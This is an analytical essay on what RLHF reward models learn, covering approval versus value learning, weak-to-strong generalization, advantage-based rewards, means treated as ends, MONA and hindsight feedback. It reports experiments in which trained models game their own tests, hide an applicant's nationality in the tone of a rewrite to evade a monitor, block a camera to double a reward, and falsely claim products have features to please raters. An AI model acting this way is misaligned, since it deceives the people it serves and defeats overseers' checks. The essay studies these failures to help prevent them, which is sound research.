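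### Three readings of the same score

In the online shop example, one patch to the code that reads the checkout form looks elegant but silently corrupts the monthly accounts. Suppose 100 programmers compare it with the fussier patch that leaves the accounts alone, and 80 prefer the elegant one. The reward model learns to score the elegant patch about 1.4 higher. There are at least three ways to interpret that difference.

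- As a forecast of the rater's verdict, it means that about 80% of similar programmers would choose the elegant patch. This is correct. A policy that maximises such a score is seeking approval.
- As an estimate of the preference behind the verdict, it means that the elegant patch is better at giving programmers what they want. This is false, because they want a working checkout and correct accounts. A system that used the score in this way would be a value learner, though in this case a mistaken one.
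- As a copy of the rater's judging, it means that the network does what the programmers did when they compared the patches. This is imitation learning, but what the network imitates is an evaluator.

Nika and colleagues adopt the second reading. They assume a "latent reward function", treat it as the ground truth, and describe RLHF as estimating it. Rawat is closer to the first reading. He describes the reward model as approximating human preferences rather than the true reward, which nobody observes. He adds that RLHF is not an inverse problem in the sense that inverse reinforcement learning is, because it doesn't aim to explain observed behaviour.

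Imitation is the most literal description of how developers train a reward model. They record which of two answers people chose and train a network to make the same choice, just as they would train one to copy demonstrations. But this does not make the policy an imitator, since raters can recognise good answers that they could not have written.

A comment on *What is narrow value learning?* describes a case where copying a person and learning a reward lead to different behaviour. A person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the agent can do X but not Y. An agent that copies the person will do X half the time and try and fail to do Y the other half. An agent that has learned a reward function will find that X earns an acceptable reward and do X every time. A policy trained against a reward model behaves like the second agent, even if the reward model itself copies how someone judges.

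If a network imitates a judge and a policy maximises the network's score, the policy is maximising a prediction of the judge's approval. The imitation and approval readings therefore describe the system as a whole in much the same way. The substantive disagreement is over whether the score predicts the judge's verdict or estimates something underlying it.

### Why the value reading needs a model of error

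To infer what people want from what they choose, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general version of the usual assumption. They treat a person's behaviour towards a robot as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person is more likely to choose options with a higher reward:

P(person chooses c) is proportional to exp(β × r(c))

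Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of feedback as evidence about a single underlying reward by interpreting each as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours being compared, while in a demonstration they are all the behaviours the person could have shown. Even switching the robot off is a choice, which shows that the person would rather the robot stop where it is than carry on with what it was about to do.

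β measures how rational the person is. When β is zero, choices are random. When β is large, the person almost always picks the best option, so each choice acts as a firm constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as the others. With two options and β equal to 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons alone cannot determine β and the scale of the rewards separately, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged.

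This models human error, but only as random slips, which are more common when two options are close. For any positive β, the better option wins more than half the time, so whichever answer wins more than half the time must be the better one. The model cannot represent 80 programmers making the same mistake. A value learner that used it would conclude that the elegant patch was better and give it the same score as an approval predictor would, so the value and approval readings would differ only in name.

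Suppose instead that raters respond to an answer's real worth r plus its superficial appeal b, such as length, confidence or neat code. Their choices then depend on the difference in r + b. The 80 programmers' choices imply that this difference is about 1.4. The elegant patch might be better by 1.4 and have no extra appeal, or it might be worse by 1 and have 2.4 more appeal. Both explanations fit the comparisons equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind won't distinguish them. Developers would need other information, such as verdicts from programmers who had traced every use of the code.

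Christiano had made this point about value learning in general. His "easy goal inference problem" assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought the problem remained wide open even with these advantages. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system mimic that person. To do better, the system needs a model of which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano called this error model "the main affair".

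Christiano also doubted that ordinary machine learning could supply an error model. Developers normally prefer the model that predicts more accurately, but accuracy doesn't show which parts of a decision were good or bad. Existing error models mostly added random noise or assumed that people choose randomly with a bias towards better actions, which is the assumption behind Bradley-Terry. He thought a realistic account of human imperfection would be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

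A perfectly accurate RLHF reward model would copy the rater's judgment exactly. This is less restrictive than copying the rater's own writing, but the model would still have the rater's blind spots. Christiano made an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is close enough. His example was driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city or running a company. By the same reasoning, comparing two short emails for politeness probably reveals what people want, but a five-minute comparison of two patches to a large codebase may not.

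More data does not solve the problem either. In a simplified setting where reward is a weighted sum of features, Nika and colleagues prove that quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves part of RLHF's shortfall. But they assume that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true reward. If a shared bias distorted every rater's scores, then by the same mathematics the system would converge on the distorted scores.

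### Is a learned reward function a direct supervisor again?

Christiano's argument about inverse reinforcement learning suggests that the distinction between approval and value might not matter much. He argued that if developers represent what they have learned as a function that scores behaviour, they are back to direct supervision and all its difficulties, including an agent that knows more about its own behaviour than its supervisor does. The argument does not depend on where the function came from, so it also applies to an RLHF reward model, which is a function of this kind learned from comparisons.

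Suppose that programmers spent two days on every patch in the training set, with full access to the code, and the reward model learned from their final verdicts. Its input would still be only the request and the patch. If two shops made the same request and received the same patch, but only one had the accounts script, the reward model would have to give both patches the same score. A policy that could read the code might distinguish the two shops, but the score could not reflect the difference. So Christiano seems to be right that better data would not remove this difficulty.

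Christiano mentioned an alternative in which the reward function scores possible states of the world instead of behaviour. In the example, it would score the state of the shop's accounts after the change, and the patch would matter only for its effects. This might avoid the difficulty, but it needs an agent that explicitly predicts the consequences of its actions and then evaluates them. He did not know whether the most effective methods would work this way, and the standard reward model does not.

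The argument does not show that the score measures approval, however. A reward model trained on five-minute verdicts and one trained on the two-day verdicts would both take a request and a patch and return a number, so both would be direct supervisors. But they would rank many patches differently, and the second model's rankings would be much closer to what the programmers want. "Direct supervision" describes the function's role in training, while "approval" and "value" describe what its scores depend on. Christiano's argument is still a good reason not to expect value learning to remove the dangers of direct supervision.

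Another reason not to treat a reward function as evidence of value learning is that, under mild conditions, any two language models define one, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that answer, multiplied by a constant. RLHF with that reward would turn the first model into the second. Neither model needs to have been trained on comparisons.

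### Preferences, behaviour and values

Under Shah's broader definition, learning from preferences over behaviour is narrow value learning whenever it produces the behaviour people want in some domain, whatever the score means. The classification therefore depends on how good the raters are. RLHF on politeness is narrow value learning if raters can judge politeness reliably. But if most raters choose the patch that corrupts the accounts, RLHF produces behaviour nobody wants and doesn't meet the definition in that domain. So Shah's and Christiano's classifications agree most closely where raters are reliable, which is also where the difference between approval and value has the least effect.

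A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture much of the content of human values, and that people's values may not all fit on a single scale. A rater who chooses a blunt answer over a gentle one may care about honesty or may just be in a hurry, but the comparison is the same either way. If raters cannot weigh honesty against kindness and split evenly, the reward model learns that the two answers are equally good, though the raters might have said something quite different if asked to explain.

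This objection counts mainly against the value reading, and it would apply even if raters never made mistakes. It is less of a problem for the approval reading, which involves no claim about why people chose as they did. The loss function doesn't require a network to work out people's reasons, but a defender of the value reading could reply that the network might still do so from thousands of varied comparisons, with help from what it learned in pretraining.

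### A test that separates the readings

The two readings predict different behaviour when raters make a systematic error that the model has enough information to detect. An approval predictor will repeat the error, because the error is part of what it predicts, while a value learner will correct it. For example, if a reward model had access to the accounts script, an approval predictor would score the elegant patch by what programmers say about it, and a value learner would score it by what it does to the accounts.

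Both conditions matter. Random errors tend to cancel out, so both kinds of model give similar scores. If the model lacks the relevant information, even a value learner will get the answer wrong. The copied summaries in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues aren't quite a valid test for this second reason. The reward model learned the raters' tolerance of copying, but the comparisons contained no evidence that the researchers had wanted something else.

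A reward model is usually measured by its accuracy on new comparisons. This can't distinguish between the readings, because it counts agreement with raters as success, and a model that corrected the raters' errors would score lower. Accuracy mainly shows how well the model predicts raters' choices. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If raters choose independently and have the same probability of preferring a given response, the best possible predictor would be right between 73% and 84% of the time. It would be 73% if raters were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. OpenAI's reward models reached 69.6% on raters whose data they had not trained on, which is below that range, so they predicted even approval imperfectly.

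The test is also worth running because the loss function alone doesn't determine what a reward model learns in practice. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, minimising the loss would reproduce the raters' errors. Real training uses limited data and a network that already represents a great deal about the world. If that network can learn the truth more easily than the raters' mistakes, it may end up closer to the truth than its training data.

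### Strong models with weak teachers

The closest experiment to this test is in OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small language model in place of the fallible rater. They trained it on correct labels and then had it label new examples, on which it made some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do.

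The main measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered. If the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 70% when trained on correct labels, the gap is 10 points. A large model that scores 61% when trained on the small model's labels has recovered 10% of that gap. It would recover 0% if it copied the small model perfectly and 100% if it matched the score it gets with correct labels.

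On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering commonsense questions, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. In reward modelling on OpenAI's own comparison data for ChatGPT, the larger model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size.

Burns and colleagues found direct signs of copying. On all their tasks, the larger model often agreed with its smaller teacher, in many cases more often than the teacher was right, so it had learned some of the teacher's errors. When the difference in size was large, accuracy on the reward-modelling task rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. The model appeared to learn something useful before it started fitting the teacher's mistakes. But larger students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller ones did.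 The researchers suggested that the errors of smaller models may be hard to fit when data are limited.

They also tried to make the larger model rely more on what it had already learned. On the language tasks, they added a term to the loss that strengthened the model's confidence in its own predictions when these differed from the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modelling, they first trained the larger model to predict the text of all the answers in the comparison data, without labels showing which ones people had preferred. This raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They reached 30–40% only by also stopping the training at the point that scored best against the correct labels, which they acknowledged was cheating.

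On this evidence, ordinary reward-model training produces something close to an approval predictor, with a modest tendency to correct its teacher's errors. The changes to training suggest that this balance can shift. But the "correct" labels in the reward-modelling task were themselves human comparisons. A model that recovered the whole gap would have learned what human raters prefer from a small model's poor imitation of them, without correcting any mistake the raters shared.

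Models trained on human ratings may also do worse than this result suggests. The larger models had trained on an enormous amount of text by people but none by small language models, so small-model errors were unfamiliar to them. Burns and colleagues warned that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, which could make human errors easier to copy. They also noted that their models had probably seen many of the tasks in some form during pretraining, which would make the right answers easier to recover.

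### Whether the corrections carry over

Later work found larger gains with newer models, but the gains were unreliable. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They used three datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each model on one dataset, then tested it on new comparisons from that dataset and on the other two datasets about the same quality.

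With ordinary training, the larger model beat its teacher on the familiar dataset in 9 of 12 cases. For Meta's Llama models, it recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap, compared with about 10% in the OpenAI experiment. The gap was only about 2 to 5 points of accuracy, so even the high percentages represent small gains. The difference in size between teacher and student was also far smaller than in most of OpenAI's tests.

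If the larger models had learned what helpfulness is, their advantage should have carried over to other helpfulness datasets. Sometimes it did. A Llama model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset beat its teacher by 1.7 points on that dataset and by 5.8 points on HelpSteer3. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the advantage was only 0.6 points. Across all the tests, students with ordinary training fell about 1 point short of the ceiling on familiar data and 6.4 points short on unfamiliar data. Weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of the larger shortfall. The rest remained even when the models trained on the original labels, so it seems to be a general feature of reward models and not just a result of weak labels.

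We would expect these results if reward models mostly learn the habits of a particular group of raters, but the results do not prove that they do. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answer styles and annotator instructions, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. The raters may also have wanted different things, in which case even a perfect value learner trained on one group's values would lose accuracy when tested on another's.

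### What the base model contributes

Christian and colleagues found that reward models also contain preferences that came from neither the rater's verdicts nor the rater's values. They studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

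Some of the same researchers had used this method in 2025 on two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom". The 2026 study found that this was part of a pattern across 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama models gave to these words before reward training.

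To rule out other explanations, they trained reward models on a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two reward models narrowed only during the first third or so of training. In runs with other amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome most of the difference. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons.

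Since the raters' choices were identical, neither those choices nor the raters' values can explain why one model scores "freedom" higher and the other scores "love" higher. The comparisons only partly determined these scores, and the pretrained network determined the rest. The effect may be smaller on ordinary requests, because single words are unusual answers and few datasets are likely to contain many comparisons like these. But every reward model has to score some answers unlike any its raters saw, and those scores are partly a prediction of the raters' judgement and partly a product of the base model's training text.

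Pretraining could therefore help or harm a value learner. Le and colleagues improved their reward models by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained network's internal representations. For the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, the advantage on Anthropic's data rose from 0.6 to 4.4 points, although the method did not help in every case. Christian and colleagues examined reward models from another group that had used a related technique to preserve what the base model had learned. The Llama and Gemma versions still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but the researchers cautioned that they had not isolated the technique's effect. Still, it is plausible that staying close to pretraining, which helps a reward model generalize beyond its raters' habits, also preserves preferences that no rater expressed.

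## How far ahead the reward model looks

Christiano's three categories all describe systems that follow short-term preferences. It is not obvious whether RLHF is short-term in the same sense, because "short-term" can refer to any of three horizons.

- The unit of judgement is the stretch of behaviour that receives one score. It could be a token, a clip, an answer or a whole conversation.
- The rater's foresight is how far into the consequences of that behaviour the rater looks before judging it.
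- The optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the scores when it adjusts the policy.

How far ahead an evaluator looks can vary separately from how far ahead a learner optimises. A chess teacher might rate one move at a time but look ten moves ahead before rating it. A pupil who plays the top-rated move each turn, without considering later ratings, has an optimisation horizon of one move.

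In standard RLHF on language models, raters judge complete answers. They do this right after reading them, before anyone has acted on them, though they can consider what would happen if someone did. Training also optimises the reward for each answer separately. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because each pull of the lever has its own payoff and the next pull starts afresh. In the 2017 experiments with robots and video games, raters judged short clips, but the agent maximised the sum of the fitted rewards over much longer stretches of play.

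A policy writes one token at a time, which can obscure how far ahead the reward model looks. OpenAI's algorithm treated each token as a step and gave zero reward until the last token, when it gave the score for the whole answer. So within an answer, the policy can learn to choose an opening sentence for the ending it leads to. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, distinguish this sequence of tokens from the sequence of turns in a conversation. Because the user responds only to a finished answer, the paper counts the answer as the action and treats writing it token by token as a way of selecting that action.

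### Why a preference already contains consequences

In reinforcement learning, a reward is what an agent gains at one step. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible. (This technical sense of "value" is unrelated to what people value, so a score that behaves like a value in this sense is not evidence of value learning.) The advantage of an action compares it with the best one available:

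A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of situation s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in that situation and acts as well as possible afterwards. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed.

In chess, the reward comes only when the game ends, so almost every move earns zero. Players still prefer some moves to others because of where they lead. Similarly, reading either of two answers to a question about chest pain gains the reader nothing in itself, but a sensible rater prefers the one that gets the patient to hospital.

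Most work on learning from clips assumes that raters add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this describes people poorly. In one example, an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. A two-step clip of it heading for the goal and a two-step clip of it heading away both total −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will be indifferent. In another example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car's clip has the higher total because it has lost nothing so far, so the model predicts that raters will tend to prefer it.

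They propose that people compare clips by regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end))

Regret takes into account both what the agent gained and whether it ended up in a better or worse position. The clip heading for the goal has a regret of 0, and the clip heading away has a regret of 4.

To test the idea, the researchers taught people a delivery game in which a van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and paid a small amount for each move. The participants then compared short clips of the van. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The researchers measured how well each model predicted these choices, using a loss that would be 0.69 for pure guessing. The loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model.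 These losses mean that the summed-reward model typically gave about 54% probability to the choice a person made, and the regret model about 57%. The difference is modest, but the game put the regret model at a disadvantage, because that model assumes people can recognise the best play and the researchers had deliberately chosen a game in which the best play was hard to find.

In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues examine what happens when raters judge by regret but developers fit the scores as if raters had added up rewards. The network then learns an approximation of the advantage, which the developers mistake for a reward. Knox and colleagues argue that this has happened with language models. Chat systems hold conversations of many turns, and an agent would normally add up its rewards in a task with many steps. Developers instead trained systems such as ChatGPT as though each answer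 were the whole task, a choice the researchers call unexplained. Interpreting the score as an advantage would leave the program unchanged but explain the choice. The score would already include the answer's effect on the rest of the conversation, so the policy would only have to pick the highest-scoring answer each time.

They did not test this reinterpretation on a language model. It also needs a qualification, because the score can include only the consequences that raters foresee. The programmers who preferred the elegant patch expected fewer crashes but did not foresee the corrupted accounts, so the corruption did not affect their choice. The reward model learns something closer to the rater's estimate of the advantage than to the advantage itself.

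Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, so they also cannot separate Q from A, which differ only by the value of the starting situation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that this value cancels out when the compared clips begin in the same place. The missing level starts to matter once training adds up scores across turns.

### The receipt and the refund

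Suppose a customer asks an assistant to get a refund for a broken kettle. Only the refund matters. It is worth 1, and each turn of waiting reduces its value by a tenth. The claim requires the receipt. Raters judge one turn at a time. They score finding the receipt at 0.9, because it puts the refund one turn away. Once the assistant has the receipt, they score making the claim at 1 and fetching another copy at 0.9, because the refund is still one turn away.

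An assistant that takes the highest-scoring action each turn does the right thing. It first fetches the receipt, which scores 0.9, because giving up would score 0. It then makes the claim, because 1 is higher than 0.9.

Now suppose that training adds up the scores over a conversation of up to ten turns, which ends when the customer gets her refund. Fetching the receipt and claiming at once scores 1.9 in total. Fetching ten copies of the receipt scores 9, but the customer gets no refund. (If the assistant knows which turn is the last, it can score 9.1 by claiming on that turn. If it doesn't, fetching another copy has a higher expected total than claiming whenever the chance of a further turn is above 10%.) The raters made no mistake in giving each fetch 0.9 for the prospect of a refund, but the sum counts the same prospect again every turn.

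Advantages do not have this problem. The customer's situation is worth 0.9 before the assistant finds the receipt and 1 afterwards. Subtracting these values from the scores gives 0 for finding the receipt, 0 for making the claim and −0.1 for each unnecessary copy. Over ten turns, collecting copies now totals −0.9, while getting the refund totals 0. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that adding up exact advantages leaves the best policies unchanged, because the highest possible total is zero and an agent reaches it only by taking a best action every time.

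A fitted reward model will seldom be this exact, because its scores can be shifted up or down by different amounts for different prompts. If every score after the receipt turns up is 0.2 too high, the claim scores 0.2 and another copy scores 0.1. The predicted comparisons don't change, but nine more copies now earn a total of 0.9, while the claim earns 0.2.

Knox and colleagues found this pattern in small simulated grid worlds with artificial preferences. They looked for loops, which are sequences of actions that return the agent to where it started. If any loop had a positive total, an agent that added up its scores could keep raising its total by repeating that loop forever. If every loop had a negative total, the agent could avoid further losses by finishing, even in tasks where it should have kept going. Adding up the scores performed differently from choosing one step at a time in 75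 of 1,080 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those. The researchers recommend choosing the action with the highest advantage directly, which is simpler and needs no further training against the score.

### Means treated as ends

Nearly all of the receipt's score was anticipation of something else. A far smaller share can do as much damage, according to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They say that a learned score conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

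(1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0 and up to 1. A β of 0.01 would mean that the score is almost entirely reward, with a trace of anticipation.

The main example has three states. An agent earns 0 per step in a common state, −1 in a state that serves only as a means to the goal, and a large reward M in the goal state. It can move or stay. Moving out of the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step, so the agent usually waits there a long time. From the means state, it can go straight to the goal or stay indefinitely. From the goal, it returns to the common state.

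When M is 100 and ε is 1/100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned score is right everywhere except at the means, where it gives 5 instead of −1, an error that still leaves it at only a twentieth of the reward for the goal. An agent that keeps making the round now scores about 1.03 per step, while one that stays at the means scores 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned score will therefore stay there permanently and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

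Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in their example at any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, once M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show how ordinary reward modelling could cause conflation, assuming that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. If raters compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the standard method returns the value function, up to an additive constant. This is complete conflation (β = 1). Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

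This result is consistent with the proof that exact advantages are harmless, because the two concern different kinds of score. Marklund and colleagues attach the score to a state, however the agent got there, so holding a receipt is worth 0.9 every time. An advantage scores an action in a particular situation, so fetching a second receipt can score worse than fetching the first. A language-model reward model scores an answer to a prompt, so it could represent advantages. But nothing in its training fixes the overall level of its scores for each prompt, so adding them up could still reward the means rather than the end.

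An environment is vulnerable when the agent cannot obtain the valuable outcome often but can repeat some step towards it without limit. The refund meets both conditions, as does Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues published experiments with learned rewards in which the agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, with a reward model fitted to comparisons of professional transcripts. Asking a patient to resist hand-washing for one minute is a good early step, so the reward model would score it highly. A cured patient needs no more sessions, so the therapist could collect more reward by never moving beyond the one-minute exercise.

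The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. The researchers expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where learned scores will mix reward and anticipation less neatly. But the Atari result shows that the basic problem can occur with a neural network and human feedback.

### One step at a time, with far-sighted approval

If adding up scores causes the trouble, developers could simply not add them up, even in tasks with many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent receives any immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training makes actions with a high combined reward more likely but never credits an action for later rewards, so all long-range planning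 has to come through the overseer's approval.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward for something the designers would not want. The researchers compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

In a programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. It earned rewards for valid and correct tests, even if they weren't thorough, and for code that passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the outset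 that it was a bad programmer, which they think affected learning in subtle ways.

In a lending task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. By design, cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than those of an English applicant with identical figures, then used the tone to decide. It scored higher than any model could have without using nationality, and the monitor almost never penalised it. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without that information. Changing the nationality on an application greatly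 reduced the ordinarily trained model's performance but did not affect the MONA model's.

In the last environment, a simple grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it recorded a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push both in and collect two rewards. Agents with longer optimisation horizons were more likely to do this, and the one-step agent did not.

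The researchers designed these small environments to produce the problem, and the two with language models had only two steps each. They also expected ordinary training to produce collusion in another environment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The agents explored collusion but settled on honest bidding, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as having a similar aim, and the two are closely alike, since Arthur also relied on Hugh for foresight. MONA also shows how such an agent can do better than an imitator. The researchers prove that the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the expected result of taking an action and then letting the expert finish the job.

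The drawback of MONA is that the agent learns only plans whose usefulness the overseer can see in advance. AlphaGo's Move 37 would be hard or impossible to learn this way, because experts first took it for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems whose plans nobody could evaluate, not for those of early 2025, whose reward hacks they thought people could still detect and correct.

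MONA does not prevent a single bad action that earns high approval. A model can still flatter a user or write code that hard-codes the expected test results. It also still has an incentive to mislead its overseer about the current action, but it has no incentive to use one step to set up a higher reward at a later one. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge accurately, and it is unclear how small those would have to be for a system much more capable than its overseer.

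### Feedback after the outcome

MONA is only as good as its overseer's foresight. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on raters' foresight also causes problems, because if raters score advice by how well they expect it to turn out, a model can raise its score by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they score the advice.

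The main setting was a shop in which a chatbot had information about the features of three products and the customer did not. A larger language model played the customer, decided whether to buy something, and compared the service of two chatbots. Under standard RLHF, it made this comparison right after the purchase. Under RLHS, it first received some information about how the purchase had turned out, such as whether a television that was supposed to have 8K resolution really did.

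When the model was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction ratings rose throughout training while the real benefit to the customer fell below zero. In one example, none of three televisions had 8K resolution, but this model claimed that two did. The model trained with hindsight truthfully said that none did.

In a study that followed, 200 people talked to one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy, rated the service, and rated it again after learning the outcome. The benefit score was −1 for a product that failed the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

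| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Hindsight feedback (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good until people found out what they had bought, so an ordinary rater would have had almost no reason to prefer the better one. The evidence is limited because the training feedback came from a language model, although the participants were real. The researchers also assigned the requirements, such as 8K resolution, which are much easier to check than the results of most advice. For this study, Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the result is more about when the judgement is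 made than about the fitted score.

Farquhar and colleagues warn against hindsight for the opposite reason. In a variant of the lending task, they based approval for the rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, even though it was still optimised over only one step. Approval based on results rewards any method that produces them, including methods no overseer would endorse.

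The two findings are compatible. In the shop, the outcome was a plain fact about a television, and the risk came from the rater's expectations. In the lending task, a high score was a sign that something was wrong, and an overseer who looked only at the score would have approved. Hindsight is likely to help when people can check the outcome and the outcome covers most of what they care about. When the outcome measure can be gamed, foresight gives more protection, provided the overseer has enough of it.

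### What a short horizon settles

In *Act based agents*, a page on Arbital, Christiano argues that act-based systems tolerate errors. He describes the right behaviour as surrounded by a large crater of good-enough behaviour, so that a system that lands anywhere in the crater eventually reaches the right behaviour.

The refund example roughly shows how much a short horizon contributes to this tolerance. The assistant that chooses one turn at a time gives the refund if the receipt scores anywhere between 0 and 1. For the assistant that adds up ten turns, any score above about 0.11 makes ten receipts worth more than a prompt refund. The same reward model can therefore be well within the range of error that one policy tolerates and far outside the range for another.

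Standard RLHF is on the tolerant side, at least in its training incentives. Its policy gains nothing by giving a worse answer now to get a higher score later in the conversation. This separates it from an ambitious value learner.

How far ahead the reward model looks does not help to choose among Christiano's three categories, however, because all of them are act-based. An imitator, an approval-directed agent and a narrow value learner would each fetch the receipt for a different reason, and all three act one step at a time. The rater's foresight does not settle the question either, because a policy could treat even a far-sighted rating as the thing to maximise or as evidence of what the customer wants.

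How much thought goes into a preference is also separate from how far ahead it extends. The post *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with the chess program AlphaZero, whose long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its network suggests immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it settles on after a long search. Both short-term preferences concern only the next move. Hindsight feedback would therefore bring RLHF nearer to preferences on reflection without lengthening its optimisation horizon.

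The work on means and ends also bears on narrow value learning, because Christiano's narrow value learner is supposed to learn instrumental preferences. A system that learned the customer wanted her receipt would be working as intended. The harm comes from giving those preferences to a system that accumulates them. If RLHF is narrow value learning, its safety depends on developers using the learned preferences for one decision at a time and then consulting people again.

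Another objection is that training incentives may not determine a model's goals. The researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of short-sighted training in 2020, partly because a model might learn to pursue goals of its own while carrying out a task. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the encouragement that reinforcement learning gives to multi-step hacks. A policy may have picked up longer-term aims from other sources, such as pretraining or a character that its developers tried to give it. So although a short optimisation horizon is good evidence about what RLHF rewards, it is weaker evidence about what the resulting model will do.

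### Longer conversations and agent tasks

An assistant that books a trip or repairs a large program may take hundreds of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. For such tasks, developers have to lengthen at least one of the three horizons.

Designers can keep judging each action separately and rely on the rater's foresight, as MONA does. This preserves the act-based design, but someone has to judge many more actions, often without knowing what the agent will do next. Raters could delegate the prediction to experts or to a prediction market, in which traders bet on results. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders who noticed an applicant's nationality hidden in a loan summary would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

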